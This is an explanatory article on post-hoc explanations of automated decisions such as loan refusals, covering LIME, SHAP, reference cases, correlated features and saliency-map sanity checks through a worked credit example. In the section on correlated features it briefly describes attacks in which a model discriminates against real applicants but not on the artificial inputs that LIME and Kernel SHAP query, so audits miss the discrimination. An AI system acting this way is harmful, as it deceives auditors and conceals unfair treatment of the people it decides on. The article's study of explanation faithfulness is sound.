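# Post-hoc explanations of automated decisions: what they tell non-experts and policy makers, and how faithful they are

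## What is a post-hoc explanation, and what would make it faithful?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of why an automated system reached a decision. People or software produce it after the model behind the decision is finished, without changing the model. Lenders use automated systems to score loan applications, hospitals to estimate a patient's risk of disease, and courts to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Many of these systems use models too complicated for anyone to follow from input to output, and research on explaining them has become its own field, called explainable AI or XAI. An explanation can be a list of weighted factors, a coloured image, a similar past case, a "what if" statement or a paragraph of prose.

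An automated decision usually has two parts. A model takes in facts about a case, called features, and returns a number, such as the estimated chance that a borrower will default. A rule then turns that number into a decision, for example by refusing every application with an estimated chance above a cut-off. The model and the rule together make up a decision system.

A person can trace a short decision tree, or a formula with a handful of terms, step by step from the facts of the case to the result. Such a model is interpretable by design and needs no separate explanation. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that in such cases "the model itself is the explanation".

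A neural network with millions of parameters offers no such path. Post-hoc methods are meant for models like this, and they apply a separate procedure to the finished model. Many don't need access to the model's internals. They feed it inputs, record the outputs and infer an explanation from the pattern. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) points out that the explanation is an output of the explanation method, not of the model, so it may misdescribe what the model did. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) goes too far in describing such explanations as approximations of a system's outputs, constructed by a mechanism with no formal connection to the original model. A method that queries the model depends on the model's actual outputs, and with a very small model it can collect them all. But an explanation can match the outputs and still be wrong about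 how the model arrived at them.

The label "interpretable by design" deserves some caution too. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat it as a claim that someone has to verify. They point to attention weights, numbers inside a language model that researchers had read as a record of which words mattered, until later experiments cast doubt on that reading. (Whether lenders and courts should use only interpretable models is a separate dispute.)

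Official documents differ in how they define "explainability" and "interpretability". *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper on financial regulation, uses "explainability" for why a model gave an output and "interpretability" for how it got there. It notes that NIST assigned the two words the other way round in a 2023 document. Readers who find either word in a guideline therefore have to check how it is defined there.

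### One decision or the whole model

A borrower who has been refused a loan wants a local explanation, which covers a single decision. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all the cases it might be used on. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) illustrates the difference with a farmer, who may want to know the reasons for one forecast before planting, and a government body setting water policy, which may need to understand the whole model.

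If a model is interpretable by design, the same formula explains both its general behavior and its individual decisions. Its coefficients apply to every case, and entering one applicant's values explains that applicant's result. Post-hoc explanations apply less reliably beyond the cases they were made for. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list as a limitation that an explanation may stop being true when extended to a broader population. A summary that holds for most applicants can also be wrong about the applicant who asks for an explanation.

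### The score and the decision

Explaining a model's score is different from explaining the decision a lender makes with it. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) gives an example from credit. A model may estimate that an applicant has a fairly high chance of default, and the lender may still grant the loan because the interest rate is high. An explanation of the prediction therefore leaves out the lender's part in the decision.

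An invented lender shows how far apart the two can lie. Its model uses three yes/no features and counts a yes as 1 and a no as 0:

- A: the applicant's income is above a cut-off.
- B: the applicant's card use is low.
- C: the applicant has had no debt-collection account in the last 24 months.

The formula is

Score = 20 + 10A + 10B + 20C + 40AC

and the lender approves every application that scores 60 or more. The last term adds 40 points only when A and C are both 1. Three yes/no features allow eight kinds of applicant.

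| A (income) | B (low card use) | C (no debt collection) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 30 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 40 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 40 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 90 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 | approve |

An applicant needs both A and C to be approved. Those with both score at least 90, and everyone else scores at most 50. Feature B always adds exactly 10 points, which is never enough to turn a rejection into an approval.

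The applicant whose refusal needs explaining has A = 0, B = 1 and C = 0. Her income does not clear the cut-off, her card use is low, and she has a debt-collection account from the last two years. She scores 30 and the lender refuses her. Every applicant gets 20 points, so the other 10 come from her low card use. An explanation of her *score* could therefore mention only B, but an explanation of her *refusal* has no reason to mention B except to tell her that it made no difference.

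This model needs no post-hoc explanation because anyone can read it off the table. That also lets anyone check an explanation of it against what the model computes, which is seldom possible with a large network.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues constructed a starker case, also with three yes/no features. The decision is positive when the score reaches 1, and either of two features is enough to reach it. The third feature raises the score from 2 to 22 when the other two are present, but it never changes a decision. SHAP, a popular method for giving features weights, still rates it the most important, at 10 points against 6 for each of the others. They add that this is not a flaw in weighting methods, since nobody designed them to explain decisions.

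### Faithful, plausible, understood, trusted

Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Other writers call this fidelity or correctness, and Phillips and colleagues call it explanation accuracy. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Comprehension is what a person can correctly state or predict after reading the explanation, which can differ a lot from how well they feel they understood it. Forward simulation tests comprehension by asking people to predict the model's output from the input and the explanation. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on the system.

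None of these guarantees the others. Suppose the lender sends the refused applicant a letter with the formula, using internal code numbers in place of the features' names. The letter is perfectly faithful, but she finds it unconvincing, cannot use it to predict anything, and thinks no better of the lender. If the letter instead says she was refused because she recently changed jobs, she may find that believable. But the model has no such feature, so the reason is false and will not help her predict another case. She may also still distrust the lender.

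An explanation can also produce comprehension without being true or trusted, but only by coincidence. A letter might say that the lender approves every application made through its Harbour Street branch. This is false and she finds it absurd, but if that branch's applicants this month happen to be exactly the people with both A and C, she will predict every decision correctly. She may also keep trusting the lender after reading a page of meaningless jargon, because her family has banked there for thirty years.

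Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning, and acts on something that may have played no part in the prediction. Sun's Copenhagen doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), warns of the same danger in language models, where a readable, persuasive explanation can give people unjustified confidence in an output and hide how the model fails. An explainer who wants to be believed has a motive to write such explanations, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) concludes that the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations is an ethical issue.

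An explanation can help people make better decisions without telling them anything true about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a fictional system that marks the words in a text that supposedly drove the model's output. It marks random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation when the output is wrong. Users find the marked words more sensible than the marked punctuation, so they accept correct outputs more often and do better at their task, even though the marks have nothing to do with what the model computed. Asking people whether an explanation looks faithful does not establish that it is, because anyone who could judge that would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

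Faithfulness concerns only how the model reached its decision, whether or not the decision was right. Phillips and colleagues distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision, and a faithful explanation of a mistaken decision would reveal the mistake. A faithful explanation also need not be a good argument. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the computer scientist Oana-Maria Camburu, who warns against confusing faithfulness with a sound argument for the correct answer, since the model may have reached the same answer another way. Faithfulness to the model also doesn't establish what causes what in the world outside it. If a lender's system refused someone because of their low income, that does not show that low incomes cause defaults.

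A faithful explanation of the decision has to convey to the refused applicant that she lacks both A and C, that approval requires both, and that her card use did not count. "Your income was too low" is true but incomplete. It misleads her if she concludes that a higher income would have been enough, because with A added and nothing else changed she would score 40.

Explanations are usually only partly true in this way, because they approximate the model's reasoning and so lose information. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They propose that researchers treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask for which models, tasks or inputs an explanation is faithful enough to use. That seems the right standard for anyone who has to act on explanations, but someone still has to decide how faithful is enough, and a lender and an applicant it has refused may disagree.

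Whatever its faithfulness, an explanation reaches people in one of three broad formats:

- A visual explanation draws the influence of the features as a chart or, over an image or a text, as a heatmap, with stronger colour where the input counted for more.
- A written explanation gives reasons in words, from a one-line "what if" statement to a language model's own account of its answer.
- An example-based explanation shows other cases, such as past applicants who resembled this one, and leaves the comparison to the reader.

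### Who asks, and why

People don't ask for an explanation of most automated decisions. Burkart and Huber (2020) note in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* that an applicant who gets a loan will probably never want a detailed explanation, while one who is refused will find the reasons interesting and helpful. They also mention aircraft collision-avoidance software, which has run for years without explanations. Good results are enough there because people understand the problem well and can describe it precisely.

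A person affected by an automated decision tends to have several questions. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, a framework for describing explanation methods, opens with a loan applicant who wants to know why the system refused her, whether that was fair, and what would have to change for a different outcome. In some countries, the law entitles such applicants to reasons. They usually know little about credit scoring and even less about machine learning. Zhong insists that giving an explanation is separate from making sense of it, so whether the applicant understands the explanation is an empirical question.

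Officials who act on a case, such as loan officers, doctors or judges, have to decide whether to follow the output or overrule it, often quickly. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) calls people like these "operators", who know their own field well but have little technical knowledge. Fernández-Loría and colleagues cite a field study of a radiology department where AI systems slowed the doctors down. The recommendations often conflicted with the doctors' own judgement, and because the doctors could not see what they were based on, they often fell back on their own diagnoses. A loan officer looking at the score of 30 would want to know that the debt-collection account affected it, if only to check that the account belongs to the right person.

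Giving such officials more technical detail may not solve the problem. According to *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026), studies of people working with AI show that an explanation that does not suit its reader can lead to inappropriate reliance, even when its evidence is technically correct.

Developers want explanations so they can find faults. They often lack knowledge of the field where the model is used, but their technical knowledge lets them use detail that most other readers couldn't follow. They need the explanation to be faithful, because a repair based on a false account of the model won't fix the fault. A developer who found the 40-point bonus for A and C together would want to know whether someone intended it or it was an accident of the training data.

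The people who approve or regulate a system mostly need global explanations, because they must judge whether the system as a whole is lawful, fair and reliable, though complaints will also require them to examine single cases. In finance, this group includes board members. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that many supervisory guidelines expect directors and senior managers to understand a firm's models well enough to challenge them. They also cite a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which half of the respondents reported only a partial understanding of the AI technologies they use, because the models came from third parties.

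Policy makers fit poorly into the usual lists of audiences for explanations. Dhar and colleagues divide the audience into developers, operators, validators and subjects. The validators are auditors and compliance officers with moderate knowledge of both the field and the technology. Their table has no row for ministers or legislators, who may have neither kind of knowledge yet decide whether a whole class of systems is acceptable. A policy maker shown the eight scores above might well ask why the lender collects data on card use when those data never change a decision, a question that an explanation of a single refusal would be unlikely to prompt.

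## How are the factors behind a decision weighted, and what do the weights mean?

The usual way to explain a score is to list the model's features, each with a number for its contribution to that score. This list is called a feature attribution. Software often displays it as a bar chart, and a lender can turn the largest negative numbers into the reasons in a refusal letter. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to calculate the numbers. LIME and SHAP are the best known for tabular data, such as loan applications.

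### LIME: imitating the model near one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). Their starting point was that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply around a single case, much as a short stretch of a winding road is nearly straight. LIME looks for a simple formula that imitates the model there. The formula is a surrogate model, and its coefficients are the explanation. The procedure has four steps:

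1. Perturb the case: make many altered copies of it, each with some of the features changed. For a text, this means deleting words at random.
2. Query the model and record its score for every copy.
3. Weight each copy by closeness, so that copies resembling the original count for more.
4. Fit a linear surrogate, which is a weighted sum of the features that comes as near as possible to the recorded scores.

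In symbols, LIME chooses the surrogate g that makes this quantity as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the model's score for the altered copy z, g(z) is the surrogate's score for it, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues used this penalty to cap the number of features in the explanation. The weight π(z) equals exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original. The user sets σ, and with a small σ only very similar copies count.

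The invented lender from the previous section has only eight kinds of applicant, so there is no need to sample. If all eight count equally, the best linear surrogate is

10 + 30A + 10B + 40C

The true formula gives A only 10 points and C only 20, plus a bonus of 40 for having both. A linear surrogate has no term for the bonus, so the fit adds half of it to A's weight and half to C's. This makes all eight of the surrogate's scores wrong by exactly 10 points. One of these errors changes the decision. An applicant with B and C but not A gets 60 from the surrogate, which would be an approval, but the lender scores him at 50 and refuses him.

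Now suppose that only the refused applicant's own case (0,1,0) and the three cases one change away from it count. The surrogate becomes

20 + 10A + 10B + 20C

and it matches all four scores perfectly. It has also lost the bonus altogether, because none of those four applicants has both A and C. For someone with A and C but high card use it gives 50, a refusal, where the lender gives 90.

LIME's own weighting falls between these extremes. If each change cuts a copy's weight to a third, for example, the coefficients for A, B and C are 20, 10 and 30. All of these are correct fits to the same model, but they differ because each defines differently which cases are near. The fit that is most accurate close to the applicant does not show the combination that would get her the loan.

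Ribeiro and colleagues warned that if a model is strongly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation of it. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered copies and showing users the result. Because the copies are sampled at random, two runs on the same case can also return different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examined several such sources of uncertainty in LIME and argued that users should not overlook them.

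Rough weights are enough for some purposes. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a program that sorted online messages into those about atheism and those about Christianity. The program was right 94% of the time on messages outside its training data. For one message, LIME's top words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A developer could see from this that the program had learned a quirk of the data, even if the weight on "Posting" was only roughly right. An applicant deciding what to do about a refusal needs more precise weights.

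### SHAP: dividing up the gap from a reference case

SHAP explains the difference between a case's score and the score of a reference case. The refused applicant scores 30 and the reference case scores 100, so SHAP divides 70 points among the features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed dividing the points with a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. In SHAP, the features correspond to the members and the score to the proceeds.

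The calculation starts from the reference case and replaces its values with the applicant's, one feature at a time, measuring how much each replacement changes the score. Because that change can depend on which features have already been replaced, the calculation repeats the process in every possible order and averages the results for each feature.

Take as the reference an approved applicant who has all three features, (1,1,1). The refused applicant is (0,1,0). Both have low card use, so replacing B never changes anything and its share is 0. That leaves two orders for A and C:

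- If A changes before C, the score goes from 100 to 50 to 30. A accounts for −50 and C for −20.
- If C changes before A, the score goes from 100 to 40 to 30. C accounts for −60 and A for −10.

The averages are −30 for A and −40 for C. Whichever feature changes first removes the 40-point bonus, so averaging attributes half of that loss to each feature.

The general formula for the share of feature i is

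φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where d is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S of features that does not include i. The score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values is v(S), so the second bracket is the change that feature i makes when it joins S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features this fraction is 1/3 when S is empty or contains both of the others, and 1/6 when it contains one of them. For A, the formula gives (1/3 + 1/6) × (−50) + (1/6 + 1/3) × (−10) = −30, as before.

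The shares always add up to the gap, here −70. A feature that never changes the score gets zero, and two features that always have the same effect get equal shares. Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that has these properties and also gives each player in the sum of two games the sum of their shares in each. Lundberg and Lee proved a similar result for explanations of models, which is a large part of the reason for SHAP's reputation. LIME has no such guarantee. The surrogate fitted to all eight cases gives the applicant a score of 20, but her actual score is 30.

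But the proof covers only the division. Someone must first define v(S) by choosing which values to fill in for the features outside S. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of 105 works, Sarpong and Commey (2026) classify attribution methods by five such choices. Three matter for LIME and SHAP: what it means for a feature to be absent, what the case is compared with, and which altered cases count as near. The other two concern methods that use the internal workings of a neural network. They conclude, "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method," and the loan example supports this even though it has only three features.

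The other obstacle is the amount of computation. The exact calculation needs a score for every subset of the features, so 20 features require more than a million scores, and Sarpong and Commey consider it generally infeasible with more than 20 features. For arbitrary models, Lundberg and Lee proposed Kernel SHAP, which fits a linear surrogate to altered cases, as LIME does. Unlike LIME, it takes its weights from Shapley's formula and forces the surrogate to match the model's output exactly for both the case and the reference. A later method, TreeSHAP, quickly calculates exact values for models built from many decision trees, a common type in credit scoring.

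### Compared with whom?

If the reference is another refused applicant, (0,0,1), who scores 40, the gap is −10 and the shares are A 0, B +10 and C −20. Income now has no share because neither applicant clears the cut-off, while card use, which had no share before, counts in her favour. The model, the applicant and her score are unchanged.

SHAP software usually averages over many reference cases from a "background" dataset. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) stresses that changing the background dataset changes the quantity that SHAP estimates. The table adds two such averages for the refused applicant, both giving equal weight to each kind of applicant in the comparison.

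| Compared with | Reference score | A (income) | B (low card use) | C (no debt collection) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved applicant (1,1,1) | 100 | −30 | 0 | −40 | −70 |
| Both kinds of approved applicant | 95 | −30 | +5 | −40 | −65 |
| All eight kinds of applicant | 50 | −10 | +5 | −15 | −20 |
| Refused applicant (0,0,1) | 40 | 0 | +10 | −20 | −10 |

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that SHAP explains why the model gave this output instead of its average output, and that there may be no case with the average output. For example, the average score could be 95 even if no applicant can score 95. But a person who asks why she was refused a loan is probably comparing herself with somebody who got one.

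An average can also hide wide variation. Merrick and Taly (2019) showed in *The Explanation Game* that a SHAP value calculated this way is the average of separate comparisons with single reference cases, so software could report their spread as well. In the third row of the table, the −10 for income is the average of eight comparisons. Income made no difference in four of them, subtracted 10 points in two and subtracted 30 in two.

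Merrick and Taly also give an example of how these charts can hide discrimination. An invented removals firm has a model that recommends applicants only if they are male and good at lifting. Nine in ten applicants are men. When Kernel SHAP explains why the model recommended a man who lifts well, it assigns 0.45 to lifting and only 0.05 to being male, because almost everyone in the comparison group is also male. With a comparison group in which all combinations of the two features are equally common, each feature gets 0.375. An official who saw only the first chart might conclude that sex hardly mattered, even though the model would never recommend a woman.

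Lenders therefore have to choose their reference cases deliberately. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) describes a US approach to explaining refusals that compares an applicant's features with the average for people who received credit, or for the general population. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) takes its reference points from cases the model would accept. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) compares each refused applicant with 50 real applicants who passed (30 in one dataset), and one version picks those the model treats most like the refused applicant. The paper notes that Shapley's rule does not determine this choice. Even recalibrating the model can change which applicants qualify as references.

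Recent papers appear to disagree about how much the choice of reference data matters. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that explanations based on a single reference are highly sensitive to it, and that data in tables rarely offer a neutral one. *RelShap* (2026) reports that the choice has a negligible effect, but it compared the training data with the full dataset and assumed that the two had much the same distribution. Two large samples of the same population should give similar answers. The result therefore doesn't show that the choice is negligible for a lender deciding between approved applicants and all applicants, because those are different populations.

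For a refusal, an approved applicant seems the natural reference case, since that comparison matches what the refused applicant wants to know. Someone still has to choose which approved applicant to use, and readers can't interpret the weights unless the explanation specifies the comparison.

### The weights are not advice

With the approved applicant as the reference, C has the largest weight, at −40. The refused applicant might reasonably conclude that she should wait to reapply until her debt-collection account is more than two years old. Her score would then be 50, and the lender would refuse her again.

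Removing the debt-collection account would gain her 20 points, not the 40 she might expect from the chart. Clearing the income cut-off instead would gain her 10 points, not 30. She would get the bonus and score 100 only if she did both. The −40 is the account's average effect over the two orders in which another person's details can be changed into hers. Adding the account lowers the score by 60 points if the income is still above the cut-off, and by 20 if it has already fallen below. Sarpong and Commey found published applied work that misread a feature's weight as the amount the output would change if the feature rose by one unit. No standard attribution method supports this reading without strong extra assumptions.

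The weights also describe her score, which can be a poor guide to the decision, as Fernández-Loría and colleagues' example showed. The same calculation works on the decision itself if an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0. With the approved applicant as the reference, A and C then get −½ each and B gets 0. C no longer outranks A, because losing either one is enough for a refusal. With the refused reference case, every weight is zero because there is no difference in outcome to explain. For a refusal letter, giving the weights on the decision seems to me more honest.

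Like other faithful explanations, the weights don't establish causes outside the model. A recent debt-collection account may be a sign of money trouble that began with an illness or a lost job, and removing the account would not end that trouble. In real life, changing one feature can also change another. If the applicant pays off the debt with her credit card, her card use rises, so she gains C but loses B. Sarpong and Commey list as a misreading the claim that a feature with a larger weight matters more to the underlying phenomenon. Establishing that would require a separate causal model.

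### Correlated features and applicants who do not exist

Both LIME and the usual form of SHAP mix values from different cases, and some of the resulting combinations resemble no real person. Suppose the lender's records contain no one with both an income above the cut-off and a recent debt-collection account. SHAP still needs a score for that combination, because when C changes before A, the route from 100 to 30 passes through (1,1,0), which scores 40.

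Suppose the model gave that combination 100 instead of 40. The second route would then run from 100 to 100 to 30, and the averages would become −60 for A and −10 for C. The two reasons would switch order, even though no real applicant's score would change. Sarpong and Commey describe attacks that exploit this. A model can discriminate against real people but not in the artificial cases that LIME and Kernel SHAP feed it, so the explanations don't reveal the discrimination.

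One remedy is to fill in the missing values only from cases that are consistent with the values already held fixed. If the applicant's debt-collection account is held fixed, for example, the method draws an income from people who have such accounts. Researchers call this conditional SHAP, and they call the version that mixes values freely marginal or interventional SHAP. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the conditional form, then simplified the calculation by assuming that features are independent. The two versions agree when that assumption holds, but it seldom holds in credit data.

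A drawback of the conditional version is that it has to estimate the true relationships among the features, which are usually unknown (*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, 2026). Some researchers train a second model to generate realistic cases, but that model also has to be checked.

A more basic objection to the conditional version is that it can give weight to a feature the model never uses. Merrick and Taly show this with a simpler hiring model, which recommends every man and no women and ignores lifting. In their invented data all the good lifters are men, so knowing that an applicant lifts well reveals that he is a man. The conditional version therefore gives 0.05 each to lifting and being male, while the marginal version gives 0 to lifting and 0.10 to being male. Someone checking the conditional result for bias would think the model relied equally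 on sex and strength.

Researchers still disagree about which version to prefer. According to Sarpong and Commey, Janzing and colleagues favour the marginal version for almost all uses because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas and colleagues prefer the conditional version for risk management because the marginal one tests the model on cases that never occur. They disagree partly about what the explanation is for. An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses sex needs the marginal version, despite its artificial cases. The conditional version suits an analyst who wants to know what a piece of information reveals about the likely score. Sarpong and Commey suggest using marginal TreeSHAP by default for data in tables, and also discussing the conditional version where features have a built-in connection.

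Another remedy is to group related features and replace them together, so that, for example, one person's card balance is not combined with another person's credit limit. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* sorts its features into six blocks, so the calculation needs only 64 model evaluations for each reference case. However, grouping makes the explanation less specific. If the revolving credit block ranks highest, the applicant cannot tell whether the problem is a high balance, a low limit or heavy use of the limit. Adding up the SHAP values of a block's individual features does not generally give the same result as treating the block as a unit. Combining blocks from different people can also still produce unrealistic cases.

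### What an attribution should come with

Since the numbers depend on so many choices, Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten things to report with any attribution. Here it is applied to the weights −30, 0 and −40:

| What to report | For the refused applicant |
|---|---|
| Model and output explained | The lender's formula; the score, not the decision |
| Features and display | Three yes/no features, shown as points gained or lost |
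| Reference case | One approved applicant, (1,1,1), with a score of 100 |
| Meaning of an absent feature | It takes the approved applicant's value |
| Path or sampling | Every order of replacement |
| Mathematical properties | Those of Shapley's rule, including a total of −70 |
| Approximation and randomness | None, since the calculation is exact |
| Sanity check | Whether the weights change when random numbers replace the formula's coefficients |
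| Faithfulness and stability | How well the weights predict changes in the score, and whether similar applicants get similar weights |
| Known weaknesses | A and C interact; income and debt collection may be correlated |

The checklist's own example is a credit-risk model with 14 features and 1,000 reference cases. According to its "known weaknesses" entry, income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, and the method understates their joint effect. A bank's board or a regulator could ask a useful question about that entry. The checklist is a proposal, not an agreed standard, and the survey behind it covers almost nothing published after 2024.

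In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) argue that whoever provides an explanation should say in plain language what the reader can and cannot conclude from it. They argue that SHAP values can be unstable for complex models even when the features do not interact, so their card for SHAP presents several explanations to show how stable these weights are. The card also includes information about whether the weights have any connection to the prediction, which is possible only if the features do not interact strongly.

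In the lender's formula, the interaction between A and C counts for more than any single feature. Anyone writing a card for the refused applicant would have to explain that the −40 beside her debt-collection account does not predict what she would gain by clearing it, and that clearing it would not get her the loan unless her income also rose.

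## What does a heatmap over an image or a text show?

A heatmap, often called a saliency map by researchers, is a feature attribution for an image or a text, with the weights drawn as colours over the pixels or words. A photograph of 300 by 300 pixels has 90,000 pixels, far too many for an exact SHAP calculation. Many heatmap methods therefore use the internal workings of the neural network to calculate a value for every pixel at once.

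### From gradients to colours

The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how quickly the network's score for a class, such as "zebra", would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. Strong colour marks the pixels where a tiny change would change the score most.

The loan formula from the earlier sections also has gradients if A, B and C can take any value between 0 and 1. For the refused applicant they are 10, 10 and 20, the same as the coefficients of LIME's narrowest fit, and they also leave out the 40-point bonus. A network's gradients can leave out important features in the same way. If a photograph already gets the highest possible score for "zebra", making one stripe slightly paler may not change the score, so the stripe gets a gradient near zero even though the score depends on the stripes.

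Integrated gradients deals with this by starting from another image, often a plain black one, and changing it gradually into the photograph. The method averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here xᵢ is the pixel's value in the photograph, x′ᵢ is its value in the starting image, f is the score, and α runs from 0 (starting image) to 1 (photograph). Software approximates the integral with about 20 to 300 intermediate images. The values add up to the difference between the two images' scores, as SHAP values do. For the refused applicant, the starting point is the approved applicant (1,1,1). A's gradient falls steadily from 50 to 10, averaging 30, and A changes by −1, so A gets −30. C gets −40 and B gets 0. These happen to match her SHAP values, but the two methods can disagree for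 other formulas.

The starting image is the reference case. If it is black, every black pixel in the photograph gets a score of exactly zero, because it hasn't changed. A zebra's black stripes would then look irrelevant, as would its white stripes if the starting image were white. Sarpong and Commey describe several alternatives, including a blurred copy of the photograph and an average over many training images. They also point out that the route from the starting image to the photograph matters. Another route gives the same total but can divide it differently among the pixels.

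Grad-CAM works with areas instead of single pixels. It is meant for convolutional networks, which search an image for patterns layer by layer. The last such layer produces a stack of coarse grids, called feature maps, and each grid records where one learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM then takes four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the class score for every cell of every feature map.
2. Average the gradients within each map. The average is that map's weight.
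3. Multiply each map by its weight and add the maps together.
4. Set negative totals to zero and stretch the grid to the size of the photograph.

The result is a soft patch of colour over part of the image. Step 4 removes any area that counted against the class. The averaging in step 2 can also produce a map that does not match what the network computed, so a later variant, HiResCAM, leaves it out.

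A language model first turns each token in a text (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers. A gradient method calculates a value for each number, and the sum of these values sets the token's colour. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021), for example, green marks the words that pushed a film review's score towards "positive" and red marks those that pushed it towards "negative". Positive and negative values can cancel in the sum, so a pale word may have had no influence or several opposing influences. Other tools, such as LIME, choose which words to highlight by deleting words and measuring how the score changes.

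| Method | What one colour value estimates |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | How fast the score would change if this pixel changed slightly |
| Integrated gradients | This pixel's share of the score difference between the photograph and the starting image |
| Grad-CAM | How strongly the patterns found in this area support the class |
| Gradient-based word highlight | The sum of the values for all the numbers that represent this word |

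Software usually rescales these values before drawing them, so a patch is bright only relative to the rest of the same picture. Some displays also drop the sign, so a strong colour shows that a pixel had a large influence but not whether it raised or lowered the score.

### Heatmaps of networks that had learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether heatmaps depend on the network they are supposed to explain. They first replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, working back from the output towards the input, and compared the heatmaps before and after. They did this in 17 stages for a network that classified photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a handwritten 0 might be labelled 7, and trained a new network until it got more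 than 95% of these labels right. The network could do this only by memorising the labels, so it could only guess on new images.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map no matter how much of the network was randomized. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that map by Grad-CAM's, did the same. When the labels were random, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer.

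With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several stages of randomisation, so someone looking at the picture would probably have noticed only the bird. But the signs of the pixels were scrambled almost at once, and with the signs included, the correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero.

A network stores everything it learns from its training data in its weights. If a heatmap looks the same after those weights are replaced with random values, it can't show what the network learned, and a developer can't use it to find a fault. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without any network, and found some of them strikingly similar. Most people expect a good explanation to outline the object, so this failure is easy to miss.

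### What a failed test proves

Later researchers accepted that a heatmap should depend on the network but questioned whether these tests measure that. Integrated gradients does poorly on them partly because its formula includes the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), which contains the picture itself and doesn't depend on the weights. When Kokhlikyan and colleagues left this factor out, the maps from a randomised image network looked random, as they should. In a language model that classified film reviews, the maps changed after randomisation with or without the factor. A method's failure on photographs therefore doesn't show that it fails on text.

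Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attributed such failures to the choice of images. When a picture contains only a handwritten digit, even an untrained network may respond to little else, so a map of the digit could be correct for both the trained and the untrained network. They designed tasks in which the correct maps for the two networks would differ. In one, each picture contained two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this test, marking the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the untrained one. They judged these maps by eye, on a few examples. Still, if a method can pass on one task, its failure on another does not show that it ignores the network altogether.

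Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change:

- **Noise scores well.** A method that ignored the network and drew fresh random dots each time would appear extremely sensitive to randomisation. Plain gradients are noisy, which helps their score.
- **Randomisation leaves part of the network intact.** If the untouched early layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after. Some networks also have connections that carry signals past a randomised layer. In one of these, the output scores still correlated clearly with the originals, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

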